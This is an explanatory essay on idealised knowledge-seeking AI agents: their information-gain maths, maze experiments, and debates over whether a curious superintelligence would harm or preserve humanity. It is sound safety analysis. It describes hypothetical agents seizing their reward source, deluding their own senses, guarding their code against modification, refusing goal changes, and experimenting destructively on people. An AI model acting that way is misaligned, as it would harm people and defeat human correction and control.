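# Would an agent that only seeks knowledge carry out drastic and destructive experiments?

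## What a knowledge-seeking agent is and what it maximises

A knowledge-seeking agent is an idealised artificial agent whose only goal is to learn as much as possible about its environment. The worry is that it would take systems apart, provoke rare events or experiment on people, because the outcomes are informative and its goal gives no weight to harm. How serious this worry is depends on what "learn as much as possible" means, which theorists have defined precisely in two ways that differ in important cases.

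The idea of a knowledge-seeking agent grew out of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. One theoretical model in this field is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI weighs every computable account of its environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but theorists use it to work out what a perfectly rational learner would do. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) argues that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because a "teacher" has to define its task by supplying the rewards. The paper proposes an agent that has no teacher and aims to explore its world completely and optimally. This agent is halfway between AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that takes no actions.

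AIXI also explores poorly. In some environments it settles on behaviour that looks good enough and never tries the alternatives, even when one of them is much better. Auer, Hutter and Orseau (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the report of a research seminar, give this incomplete exploration as the reason for seeking an agent that explores optimally. A reward-seeker has to balance exploring against using what it already knows to get reward, but a knowledge-seeker doesn't, since all it does is explore.

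### The loop, the hypotheses and the beliefs

At each time step $t$, the agent performs an action $a_t$ and the environment then returns an observation $e_t$. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far.

The agent does not know how its environment works, so it uses a set $\mathcal{M}$ of hypotheses, each a complete account of how the environment responds to actions. Given any history and any next action, a hypothesis $\nu$ assigns a probability $\nu(e)$ to every possible next observation $e$. A hypothesis is therefore closer to a whole simulated world than to a single claim such as "this mushroom is poisonous", and it includes what happens to whoever eats the mushroom. Deterministic hypotheses predict one observation with certainty at each step, while stochastic ones leave the outcome partly to chance.

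Before it has observed anything, the agent gives each hypothesis a degree of belief $w(\nu)$, its prior. In the most general version the set contains every computable environment and the prior favours simple ones, roughly in proportion to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. The agent's own prediction is the average of what its hypotheses predict, weighted by belief:

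$$\xi(e)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$$

When an observation arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

$$w(\nu\mid e)=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The agent's belief in a hypothesis rises if the hypothesis gave the observation a higher probability than the weighted average did, and falls if it gave a lower one. If the hypothesis ruled out the observation, the agent's belief in it drops to zero and stays there. The posterior becomes the prior for the next step.

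The only strong assumption here is that the set of hypotheses includes the true environment, as Aslanides (2016) points out in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that restates and tests the main agents of this theory. The choice of set also determines what a knowledge-seeker can value. It counts only shifts of belief among these hypotheses as knowledge, so a difference that none of them represents has no value to it.

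### Measuring uncertainty and learning

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution $p$ is:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The quantity $-\log_2 p(x)$ is the surprise of seeing $x$. It is 0 for an outcome that was certain, 1 bit for an even chance, and about 10 bits for a one-in-a-thousand chance. Entropy is the average surprise. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits.

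The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average extra surprise of someone who expects $q$ when outcomes follow $p$. It is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions match, and generally changes if $p$ and $q$ are swapped.

Information gain is this divergence taken from the agent's prior to its posterior, $\mathrm{KL}(w(\cdot\mid e)\,\|\,w)$. An agent that moves from 50–50 between two hypotheses to certainty gains 1 bit, and one that moves from 50–50 to 90–10 gains 0.53 bits. Aslanides instead defines information gain as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, as does Leike (2016) in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. The two definitions can give different values for a single observation. If evidence lowers an agent's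 confidence in one of two hypotheses from 90 per cent to 50, its entropy rises by 0.53 bits, so it has lost information by the second definition but gained 0.74 bits by the first. But the two definitions give the same average over all the outcomes the agent thinks possible, and since the agent chooses by that average, it takes the same actions under either.

### Two agents and one identity

The earlier of the two designs is the entropy-seeking agent, which Aslanides calls Shannon-KSA. It scores each observation by its surprise, $-\log_2\xi(e)$, so the expected score of an action is the entropy of the agent's prediction, $\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)$. The agent therefore chooses the actions whose outcomes it can least predict.

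In a deterministic world this is a sensible way to learn. Each observation refutes every hypothesis that didn't predict it, and $\xi(e)$ is the combined belief in the hypotheses that remain. If those have a total weight of one eighth, the agent scores 3 bits. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, from the same year, describes a variant with the utility $u(h)=-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of all hypotheses consistent with the history $h$. This agent maximises its utility by refuting as much of the prior weight as it can. Only the history at one distant future step counts, so the agent aims to know as much as possible by then and has no reason to hurry.

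If the environment is stochastic, an observation may be surprising because the agent was ignorant or only because the outcome was random, and $\xi(e)$ does not separate the two.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired this with the information-seeking agent, or KL-KSA, which maximises expected information gain. Aslanides derives a compact form for what an action is worth to it:

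$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}]=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

In words, an action is valuable to the extent that the individual hypotheses predict something different from the blend of them all. Writing out the divergence splits it into two parts. The logarithm of $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$ is $\log_2\nu(e)-\log_2\xi(e)$. The first term, averaged, gives minus the entropy under each hypothesis. The second gives the entropy of the blend, because the weighted hypotheses add up to $\xi$. So

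$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}]=\mathrm{Ent}(\xi)-\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)$$

Expected information gain equals the entropy of the outcome minus its average entropy under each hypothesis. The second term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. An unpredictable outcome therefore has value to the agent only if the hypotheses disagree about its probabilities. The entropy-seeking agent maximises only the first term. In deterministic worlds the second term is zero, so the two agents are equivalent, as Leike notes.

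The identity partly eases the worry and partly supports it. The agent gains nothing from destruction itself. If every hypothesis it still takes seriously gives the same odds for how a vase will shatter, smashing the vase has zero value. But if the hypotheses disagree about how it will shatter, smashing it has positive value, and the formula has no term for the loss of the vase because it contains only beliefs and predictions.

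Orseau and colleagues also show that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions that lead into traps it cannot escape. The ideal form of the agent may never finish learning, because some hypotheses agree with every observation to date and differ only about the future. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green now but will turn blue after next Tuesday.

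### A worked example

Suppose a sealed box holds mechanism A or mechanism B, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. It can open the box and see which mechanism is inside. It can press a button on the outside, which turns on a red light with probability 0.9 if the mechanism is A and 0.1 if it is B, and a green light otherwise. Or it can ignore the box and toss a fair coin.

| Action | Chance of first outcome under A | Chance of first outcome under B | Entropy of the outcome | Average entropy under each hypothesis | Expected information gain |
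|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the box | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Press the button | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Toss the coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The entropy-seeking agent is indifferent between the three because it considers the two possible outcomes of each equally likely. If a fair 256-sided die replaces the coin, the agent prefers the die to the box, because the roll has 8 bits of entropy and the box has 1, even though it would learn nothing from the roll. The information-seeking agent opens the box and would ignore a die with any number of faces.

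The knowledge-seeking agent can also gain only a limited amount of information from the button. A second press adds only 0.21 bits to the 0.53 from the first, and no number of presses can bring the total above 1 bit, because the agent started with only 1 bit of uncertainty. The entropy-seeker, by contrast, can keep collecting a bit per coin toss forever.

The agent's choice can depend on its horizon, which is how far ahead it counts what it will learn. Suppose the box is locked, and fetching the key takes two steps that teach nothing. An agent with a horizon of two steps presses the button twice and expects 0.74 bits. An agent with a horizon of three expects 0.86 bits from pressing three times, but a full bit from fetching the key and opening the box, so it fetches the key. A longer horizon can therefore lead an agent to take steps that teach it little or use up resources, only because they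 make a later experiment possible. Leike's formal definition works the same way, but replaces the single observation $e$ with whole sequences of future observations up to the horizon.

### The noise test

Aslanides built small browser simulations of these agents, including one designed to show the weakness of entropy-seeking. The world is a maze on a ten-by-ten grid of tiles. One tile holds a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.75 whenever the agent stands on it, and the agent has to learn where that tile is. In the test, called "hooked on noise", another tile next to the starting position produces random observations, drawn from a set so large that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to observe by exploring. Aslanides tested three agents: the information-seeker, the entropy-seeker, and Square-KSA, which is similar to the entropy-seeker but scores an observation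 at $-\xi(e)$, without the logarithm. He measured the share of reachable tiles that each agent visited.

Both entropy-seekers stopped exploring and watched the noise. The information-seeker ignored the noisy tile, because watching it would not change the agent's beliefs, and explored the maze normally. Aslanides designed the tile to trap the entropy-seekers, so the test shows that this failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would happen in an ordinary environment.

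Runs in the same kind of maze without the noisy tile give better evidence on that point. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps, with two different sets of hypotheses. In the "one location" set, each hypothesis places the single dispenser on a different tile. In the "tile by tile" set, the agent holds separate beliefs about every tile, so finding a dispenser on one does not change its beliefs about the others. The table gives the mean share of the maze that each agent explored, with one standard deviation.

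| Agent | "One location" | "Tile by tile" |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking (KL-KSA) | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking (Shannon-KSA) | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

With the "one location" set, the gaps are smaller than the spread between runs and are weak evidence on their own, but the agents behave differently after finding the dispenser. The entropy-seekers stay on it, even without a trap, because its irregular payouts are the last unpredictable thing in the maze. The information-seeker has by then learned everything its hypotheses allow, which is at most 6.6 bits for a hundred possible locations. Every action now has zero value for it, so it chooses at random and wanders.

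The information-seeker is clearly ahead with the "tile by tile" set, but Aslanides suspects that Shannon-KSA trails partly because the planning software works poorly with a score that has no upper limit.

The same goal produced a nearly complete survey of the maze or an aimless walk, depending on which hypotheses the designer gave the agent, so curiosity alone does not determine what an agent will investigate. An agent with nothing left to learn keeps acting, but it is indifferent between all its actions, including careless ones.

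### Why anyone would want such an agent

Besides autonomy and thorough exploration, the early papers gave a third reason, which is roughly a safety argument. A clever enough agent can seize the source of its reward signal. Auer and colleagues describe a robot whose owner rewards and punishes it by remote control. To maximise its reward, the robot should try to get hold of the remote. Knowledge seems harder to fake, and Ring and Orseau set out to show this with a thought experiment they call the delusion box.

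The box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At every step the agent may write a small program, which the box applies to incoming data before passing on the result. By default, the box changes nothing. Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use it to deceive themselves.

- An agent that seeks reward sets the box to show the maximum reward at every step. It does so at the latest once it believes in the box strongly enough. If it could otherwise expect half the maximum reward, a two-thirds probability that the box exists is sufficient.
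- An agent with a fixed goal, which it defines by what it observes, has the box display the observations that count as success, provided this is quicker than succeeding.
- An agent that seeks to predict its observations correctly makes the box emit a predictable sequence, and so blinds itself.
- The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by any of this. What comes out of the box is the output of a program the agent wrote itself, and every hypothesis that includes such a box predicts that output equally well. Watching it refutes none of them. To narrow them down further, the agent has to look at the real world behind the box.

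Ring and Orseau present these as "statements" with "arguments" and do not claim the rigour of theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers a version that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*. A few trials would still be informative, if only because the agent would learn that the box exists.

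The noise test exposes a gap in the argument. Ring and Orseau assume deterministic environments, in which their agent's surprise always reflects ignorance. If an entropy-seeking agent could feed true random noise into its own senses, it would have a limitless supply of surprise, as it did on the noisy tile. The information-seeking agent is less vulnerable because, by the identity above, a signal that has the same probabilities under every remaining hypothesis is worth zero, whether it is a fixed pattern or pure noise.

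Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. With the box available, the reward-seeker now works only to preserve its own code, because it is guaranteed the maximum reward as long as the code survives. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, since it cannot plan experiments without it, and becomes "somewhat more timorous". But survival alone does not give it knowledge, so it still has to go out and learn. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited of the four for building an artificial general intelligence. Others have since made similar public proposals for curious AI.

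Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeking agent does what its designers specified, which is a real advantage over an agent that games its own reward. This does not show that the agent is harmless, and the property they praise is what makes the worry serious. They describe the knowledge-seeker as interested in every part of its environment, most of all in the complex world beyond the delusion box. It cannot satisfy itself by manipulating its own senses, so it has to get everything it values from the things and people around it, whereas a reward-seeker with a delusion box needs nothing from them except to be left running.

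## The argument that a pure knowledge-seeker would do harm, and the argument that it would not

Some writers conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent would take people apart to see how they work, and others conclude that it would look after them because they are so interesting. Both sides assume the same goal and disagree mostly about how much knowledge the agent would lose by doing harm.

### The argument for harm

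The case rests on five premises.

1. The agent values only expected information gain.
2. For some of its questions, an intervention teaches more than passive observation.
3. For some of those questions, the most informative intervention is a harmful one.
4. In at least one such case, the future information that the agent loses through the harm is smaller than the extra information it gains.
5. The agent has the power to carry out that intervention.

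If all five are true, the agent does harm. The argument requires only one case in which all five hold, so it leaves open how often such cases arise and how bad they are.

The comparison in the fourth premise can be written out. Let $I$ be the information the agent expects from an experiment and $F$ what it expects to learn afterwards, up to its horizon. It prefers a harmful experiment to the best harmless one when

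$$I_{\text{harmful}}-I_{\text{harmless}}>F_{\text{harmless}}-F_{\text{harmful}}$$

The agent weighs the extra information from doing harm against the future information lost by it. An injury to a person or an animal counts only as far as it reduces what the agent can still learn. Killing one of a thousand similar mice may reduce this very little, while killing the last mouse of a species may reduce it a great deal, even though the two mice suffer equally.

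The premises require different kinds of evidence. The ideal information-seeking agent values only information by definition, but researchers would have to examine a trained AI system's behaviour and internal workings to find out whether it does too. Whether an agent learns more by intervening than by watching is largely a mathematical question, since for a given set of hypotheses one can calculate which of them observation alone could never tell apart.

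Mathematics can't show in general that the best experiment is a harmful one. The useful evidence comes from sciences such as physiology and toxicology, where researchers have had to choose between gentle and drastic methods. Which method is better probably varies from one question to the next. How much future knowledge the agent loses by destroying what it studies depends on how far ahead it plans, how many similar things remain to study, and how well a record can replace the original. Theorists can work this out for small models and test it with simulated agents, although a human society is far more complex than any small model. The agent's power to act depends on its abilities and on the locks, permissions and supervision around it, not on its goal.

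### The argument that a curious agent would keep people

The best reply is that most of this argument is right, but the loss would not be small. The agent can learn from something only while its hypotheses make different predictions about what that thing will do. Its hypotheses about a rock would soon make the same predictions, but people keep inventing things, changing their minds and reacting to what happened yesterday, so its predictions about them could go on differing for a very long time. Living things also carry the results of billions of years of evolution, and much of what the agent could have learned from a species is lost when it dies out. An agent with a long horizon would therefore learn far more from a living civilisation than from any experiment that ended it.

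Keeping people alive would also take few resources. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity for decades, points out in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. An agent looking for energy would find nearly all of it elsewhere.

Elon Musk has made this argument the safety plan of his new AI company, xAI. In a public audio talk in July 2023, he said he would train its models to be "maximally curious" and to seek the truth. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that such an AI would be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports that he also said all the other planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting.

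Musk has kept to the argument since, while admitting that it might fail. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that in July 2025 Musk thought AI would "most likely" be good for mankind and wanted to be there to see it even if it wasn't. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and that an AI has to be curious and has to exist to do that. It would be curious about where humanity will go, among other things, so he argued that it would want humanity to continue. He called this a matter of probabilities and did not promise that Grok, xAI's model, would keep to the mission.

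Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks without being more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity. He argued that eliminating humanity would provide material for very few extra robots, all identical, and that the AI would lose the information associated with humanity. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why an AI that wants variety wouldn't make the robots different from each other. He also complains that Musk compares humanity only with trivial alternatives, whereas a maximiser considers all of them. That complaint is fair, but it matters less if the agent can have both people and the alternatives. Patel suggested that an AI might leave people on Earth and send a million kinds of robot to other stars. The comparison endangers people only where they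 and the robots compete for the same resources.

Mowshowitz also objects that the question "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". The strength of this objection depends on what curiosity means. In xAI's summary of the 2023 talk, reproduced in the forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, the aim includes minimising the error between what one thinks is true and what is true. An agent with that goal could succeed by making the world simpler, much as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent blinded itself with the delusion box. An information-seeking agent has no incentive to simplify the world in this way, because it learns nothing from an outcome it has already made certain.

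Musk doesn't expect people to stay in control, and often compares their future to that of chimpanzees. He told Patel that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. In an interview broadcast in October 2026, he said that a curious AI may prefer to see humanity continue and spread to other planets, according to *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. On a podcast that December, he suggested that a superintelligence could watch human societies as researchers watch primates in the wild, according to Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* (2026).

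The chimpanzee comparison only weakly supports the plan. People protect chimpanzees largely because they care about the animals' survival, and a pure knowledge-seeker would not. Curiosity has also led researchers to keep chimpanzees in laboratories and infect them with hepatitis viruses to study the disease.

### Schmidhuber's version and its limit

Schmidhuber reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of what makes things interesting. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) he argues that a learner with limited computing power finds data interesting while it is getting better at predicting or compressing that data. If a learner's record of its observations takes up 1,000 bits and it discovers a pattern that lets it store the record in 900, its reward is the 100 bits saved. It gets no reward from pure noise, which has no pattern to discover, and no further reward from a pattern it already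 uses.

Schmidhuber wants to give superintelligent AI the single overriding goal of finding simple explanations for everything, according to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He expects such an AI to be fascinated by humans and protective of them. His 2017 interview with The Hindu is headlined "AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us".

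By his own theory, though, the interest is temporary. He writes in the Scientific American article that life will interest some AIs only until they "fully understand it", and that most will find space more interesting. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2018, he said that once AIs understand life, they will lose interest in it and get their most interesting information from other AIs. In a 2017 interview, BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that beings are mostly interested in those similar to themselves, and that AIs won't care much about frogs, humans or ants. He adds, though, that being smarter than ants is no reason to kill them.

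Schmidhuber gives two reasons not to be afraid of AIs. He says people are safe at first because AIs find them fascinating, and later because AIs find them dull and are busy elsewhere. But indifference protects people only as long as they aren't in the way, since AIs could harm them without being hostile to them.

The Hindu also asked Schmidhuber whether AI systems could learn ethics. He answered that children learn by playing and exploring, and that adults punish them when they burn ants with a lens, which leads them to adopt human values. In this example, children burn the ants out of curiosity and learn restraint from adults. He added that no one can prove that AIs will always do the right thing.

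### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Musk within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk prefers curiosity to a programmed morality because someone would have to choose whose morality to program. Alexander shares this worry and finds it creepy to build one culture's values into an AI. He calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, but he thinks it can't be the whole safety plan, because many scientists are curious about fruit flies and this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies".

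His main point is that an AI could find people interesting without treating them well. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing. It might find both interesting and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happens. The control group is the most convincing of these examples because it is ordinary experimental design. If the agent's hypotheses make different predictions about what misery does to people, it can expect to gain information by causing some misery and comparing the results. Shin makes the same point with Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Mowshowitz asks whether people would have a good time if an AI made them as interesting to itself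 as possible.

Alexander then questions whether leaving society intact is an efficient way to study people. An AI might do better to dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles of how they work, and simulate them in contrived situations. Crude simulations might be enough, like the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. The AI would not care whether the simulated people were conscious.

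This scenario suits an agent with limited computing power better than an ideal one. The ideal information-seeking agent already knows everything that each of its hypotheses implies, so it would learn nothing by simulating one of them. It has to observe real people to find out which hypothesis is true of them. An actual AI system could learn from simulations, because it can't work out all the consequences of what it believes. But its simulations would repeat any mistakes in what it had learned from the dissections, so it would still need some real people to check the simulations against. Alexander's example suggests that a knowledge-seeker would lose less by killing most people than Musk assumes, but it doesn't show that the loss would be close to zero.

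Alexander also expects the AI's interest in people to run out. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to studies such as how long a rat will struggle before it drowns. After a thousand years of studying human flourishing, he suggests, an AI might want to replace people with sentient lizard-people. Schmidhuber agrees that the interest runs out, and differs from Alexander mainly over what the AI does next. An agent that has lost interest in people has one less reason to spare them when its next experiment needs their land or their atoms, although the loss of interest does not by itself give it a reason to kill them. Musk's best answer would be that a growing civilisation keeps producing new things to learn, but that depends on whether the civilisation can change faster than a superintelligence can understand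 it.

Even an AI that stayed interested in people might be interested in the wrong parts of them. If fingerprints turned out to be the most complex and unpredictable thing about humans, and food culture a simple result of a few taste receptors, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed people sludge. Alexander predicts that it would instead scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, run its simulations, and finally dismantle the Earth to build a particle accelerator. He tells this partly as a joke, and later admits that the essay is a bit overdramatic. His scenarios are useful counterexamples to the claim that a curious AI must be friendly, but they don't show how likely each outcome is.

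### Whether training would produce the intended curiosity

Alexander also objects that, even if maximal curiosity were safe, nobody knows how to build it into an AI. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour, because they can't write a goal directly into the code. Many different goals can fit the same rewards.

Suppose an AI is rewarded for acting curious. It uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test. Its actual goal might still be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate matters. Or it might value complexity, but define it so that random noise is more complex than people, and eventually replace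 people with noise.

The noise example describes a mistake that an entropy-seeking agent makes, and Orseau and colleagues corrected it by changing the formula for the agent's goal. That correction requires writing the goal down, which a developer who can only reward behaviour cannot do.

This objection weakens the argument for harm as well as Musk's plan, because both assume an agent that values only information. A trained system might have picked up other values along with its curiosity, and these could restrain it or make it more dangerous. Alexander says installing a goal is no harder for xAI than for other companies, but he sees practical reasons to train AI to follow orders first. Order-following is useful in today's products, so developers can test it and fix problems before the systems become very powerful. It is also easier to reverse, because if an AI that follows orders tries being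 maximally curious and starts vivisecting people, its owner can tell it to stop.

### Curiosity as a goal and curiosity as a means

Humans often value knowledge for its own sake, as a knowledge-seeking agent does. But an agent with any other goal also needs knowledge, because it has to understand the world to change it. For such an agent, learning is a means, and its worth depends on how much it improves the agent's decisions. The standard measure is the value of information:

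$$\mathrm{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_o\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}(U\mid a,o)\big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}(U\mid a)$$

Here $U$ is whatever the agent wants, $a$ is the action it chooses and $o$ is the result of an investigation. The formula compares how well the agent expects to do by choosing after it sees the result with how well it expects to do by choosing now.

Suppose an AI wants only to make titanium cubes. Enough ore for 100 cubes lies under one of two hills, each equally likely, and the AI has time to dig up only one. If it guesses, it can expect to make 50 cubes on average. A test that reveals the right hill raises this to 100, so the test is worth 50 cubes. A test that reveals which of two equally likely species of beetle lives on the hills is worth no cubes if the beetles don't affect the digging. A pure knowledge-seeker values both tests equally, because each gives it one bit of information.

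The cube-maker has no reason to dissect anyone unless the answer would help it make cubes, so it avoids many experiments that a knowledge-seeker would find worthwhile. But it also has no reason to keep people around because they are interesting, so people lose the protection that Musk and Schmidhuber hope for.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, argues that a superintelligent AI would most likely treat curiosity as a means to other goals, and that a mind can investigate things without delighting in discovery. A human who hears a strange squawking in the bathroom goes to look out of curiosity. An AI could investigate because it has learned that strange noises are usually worth checking, and could look at an odd patch of ground only when doing so took little effort. Even an AI that started with a drive to explore might replace it with a calculation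 of what is worth investigating, which would waste less effort on useless puzzles. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't certain of this, and allow that language models may come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that anyone could persuade an AI to become curious by describing how enjoyable curiosity is. The cube-maker would predict that a curious version of itself would make fewer cubes, so it would refuse to change. The same reasoning suggests that a pure knowledge-seeker would refuse to give up its goal. They therefore give a reason to think that intelligence alone won't produce such an agent, but none to think that it would be harmless or easy to correct.

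An agent that seeks knowledge only as a means to another goal may also run huge experiments. In one of their examples, an AI that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake spends a million years and an entire galaxy trying every plausible recipe. It stops experimenting when it no longer expects to find a noticeably better cake, then turns all the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found.

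## How much more an intervention teaches than watching, and whether a stronger one teaches more

The argument that an agent seeking only knowledge would cause harm assumes that it can learn more by intervening than by watching, and that it can learn more from at least one harmful intervention than from any harmless one. Statisticians and philosophers have studied both claims for decades, mostly to help scientists learn more from fewer experiments. Their results strongly support the first claim. They support the second less strongly, because an agent can often learn from a very gentle intervention what it could not learn from any amount of watching.

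### Two lamps that always match

Suppose two lamps, X and Y, turn on and off at random. They are always on together or off together, each half of the time. The agent knows that one lamp controls the other and thinks it equally likely to be X or Y. The lamps would show the same pattern in either case, so watching them yields 0 bits about which one is in control, however long the agent watches.

Now the agent switches X on by hand. If X controls Y, then Y is certain to be on. If Y controls X, switching X on doesn't affect Y, which is on with probability 0.5. Overall, the agent expects Y to be on with probability 0.75, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Its average entropy under the two hypotheses is 0.5 bits. The difference, 0.31 bits, is the expected information gain from one trial.

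If Y is ever off while the agent holds X on, X can't be in control. Each trial in which Y is on doubles the odds that X is in control. The agent expects to learn a total of 0.55 bits from two trials, 0.90 from five and 0.99 from ten.

Herlau (2022), in *Probability trees and the value of a single intervention*, analyses this two-variable problem in general. Setting X to some value changes the agent's beliefs about which variable causes the other whenever Y's observed distribution at that value differs from its overall distribution. Observation alone doesn't change those beliefs, but it makes later interventions more useful, because an agent that doesn't yet know how X and Y vary together can't tell what a result implies. Herlau found that when one variable fully determines the other, the evidence from a single intervention grows with the logarithm of the number of earlier observations. A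 sensible knowledge-seeker would therefore often observe first and intervene afterwards.

Switching on a lamp is harmless, and the exact choice of intervention may not matter much. According to *Active learning of causal probability trees* (2022), when two variables are perfectly correlated, the first intervention teaches the same amount whichever value the experimenter chooses. If one of the variables is whether a lamp is on, switching it off would teach as much as switching it on.

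An unreliable intervention can teach the agent nearly as much as a reliable one if it is repeated. Suppose the agent can only jog the switch, which turns X on in one trial out of ten and otherwise leaves it alone, and the agent can't tell when the jog has worked. Each trial yields about 0.03 bits. But if Y controls X, the agent has a 99 per cent chance of seeing X on and Y off at least once in 100 trials. If X controls Y, the jogs make both lamps come on slightly more often, and after 100 trials the odds that X controls Y are typically about 190 to 1. The agent expects about 0.97 bits from the whole series, nearly as much as from switching X firmly. The agent needs a change that it knows came from outside the system, but the change can be small.

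### What watching can settle

The lamps are an extreme case, because in most systems watching does reveal something about causes. If one lamp always came on a millisecond before the other, an attentive observer would have a strong clue. Herlau admits that assuming observation is uninformative is "not innocent", since other researchers have found exceptions. *Optimal Experiment Design for Causal Discovery from Fixed Number of Experiments* (2017) also notes that observation alone can reveal the full causal structure under some conditions, such as when all effects are linear and the random disturbances don't follow a bell curve.

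A third variable can help too. Suppose rain and a sprinkler occur independently of each other, but both are correlated with wet grass. Wet grass can't be their common cause or a link in a chain between them, because either would make rain and the sprinkler correlated. It has to be their common effect, and an observer can work this out without touching the sprinkler.

*N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) represents a system as a causal graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It assumes that there are no feedback loops, that no unrecorded variable causes two recorded ones, that separate causal paths never exactly cancel out, and that the observer has unlimited data. Three variables can then form 25 different graphs. Observation sorts these into 11 groups but can't tell apart the graphs within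 a group, so it can identify only four of the 25 exactly.

If the agent starts out thinking all 25 graphs are equally likely, it has 4.6 bits of uncertainty. Perfect watching removes 3.2 bits on average, more than two-thirds of the total, and only the remaining 1.4 require interventions. Even so, watching alone can identify very few of the graphs.

Densely connected systems are much harder to learn by observation. If one variable in every pair directly affects the other, an agent can learn from observation that all the variables are connected, but not which one in any pair affects the other. Ten variables can form about 3.6 million such causal graphs, and an agent that thinks them equally likely still has 21.8 bits to learn after unlimited observation.

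An agent can also be active without intervening. Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016), in *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, trained neural networks to find things out by choosing where to look. In one kind of task, the network uncovered small blocks of a picture one at a time and was rewarded partly for improving its guess about the whole picture. It learned to search efficiently, and looking did not change the picture. A knowledge-seeker could learn much of what it wants to know about distant stars, old documents or the sea floor in the same way. But Bachman and his co-authors also wanted agents to ask what would happen if they did something.

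### How many interventions it takes

For larger systems, theorists count how many experiments an agent needs to find the whole graph. In the usual experiment, the researcher randomises a variable, setting it by something like a coin toss so that its normal causes can't influence it, and then sees which other variables change with it.

Under the assumptions above, Eberhardt and colleagues proved that N − 1 such experiments are enough for any system of more than two variables, even if each experiment randomises only one. The last variable needs no experiment because the experiments on the others have already tested all its connections. In the worst case, any method that randomises one variable at a time needs at least N − 1 experiments, even if it always picks the most informative one next.

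Researchers have traditionally tested whether one gene directly affects another by varying the first while holding all the other genes fixed. With ten genes at three activity levels each, this could take 295,245 experiments. Nine are enough if the researcher randomises one gene at a time and leaves the rest alone. Eberhardt and colleagues found that holding variables fixed never reduces the number of experiments needed in the worst case, so an investigator gains no advantage here from controlling the whole system.

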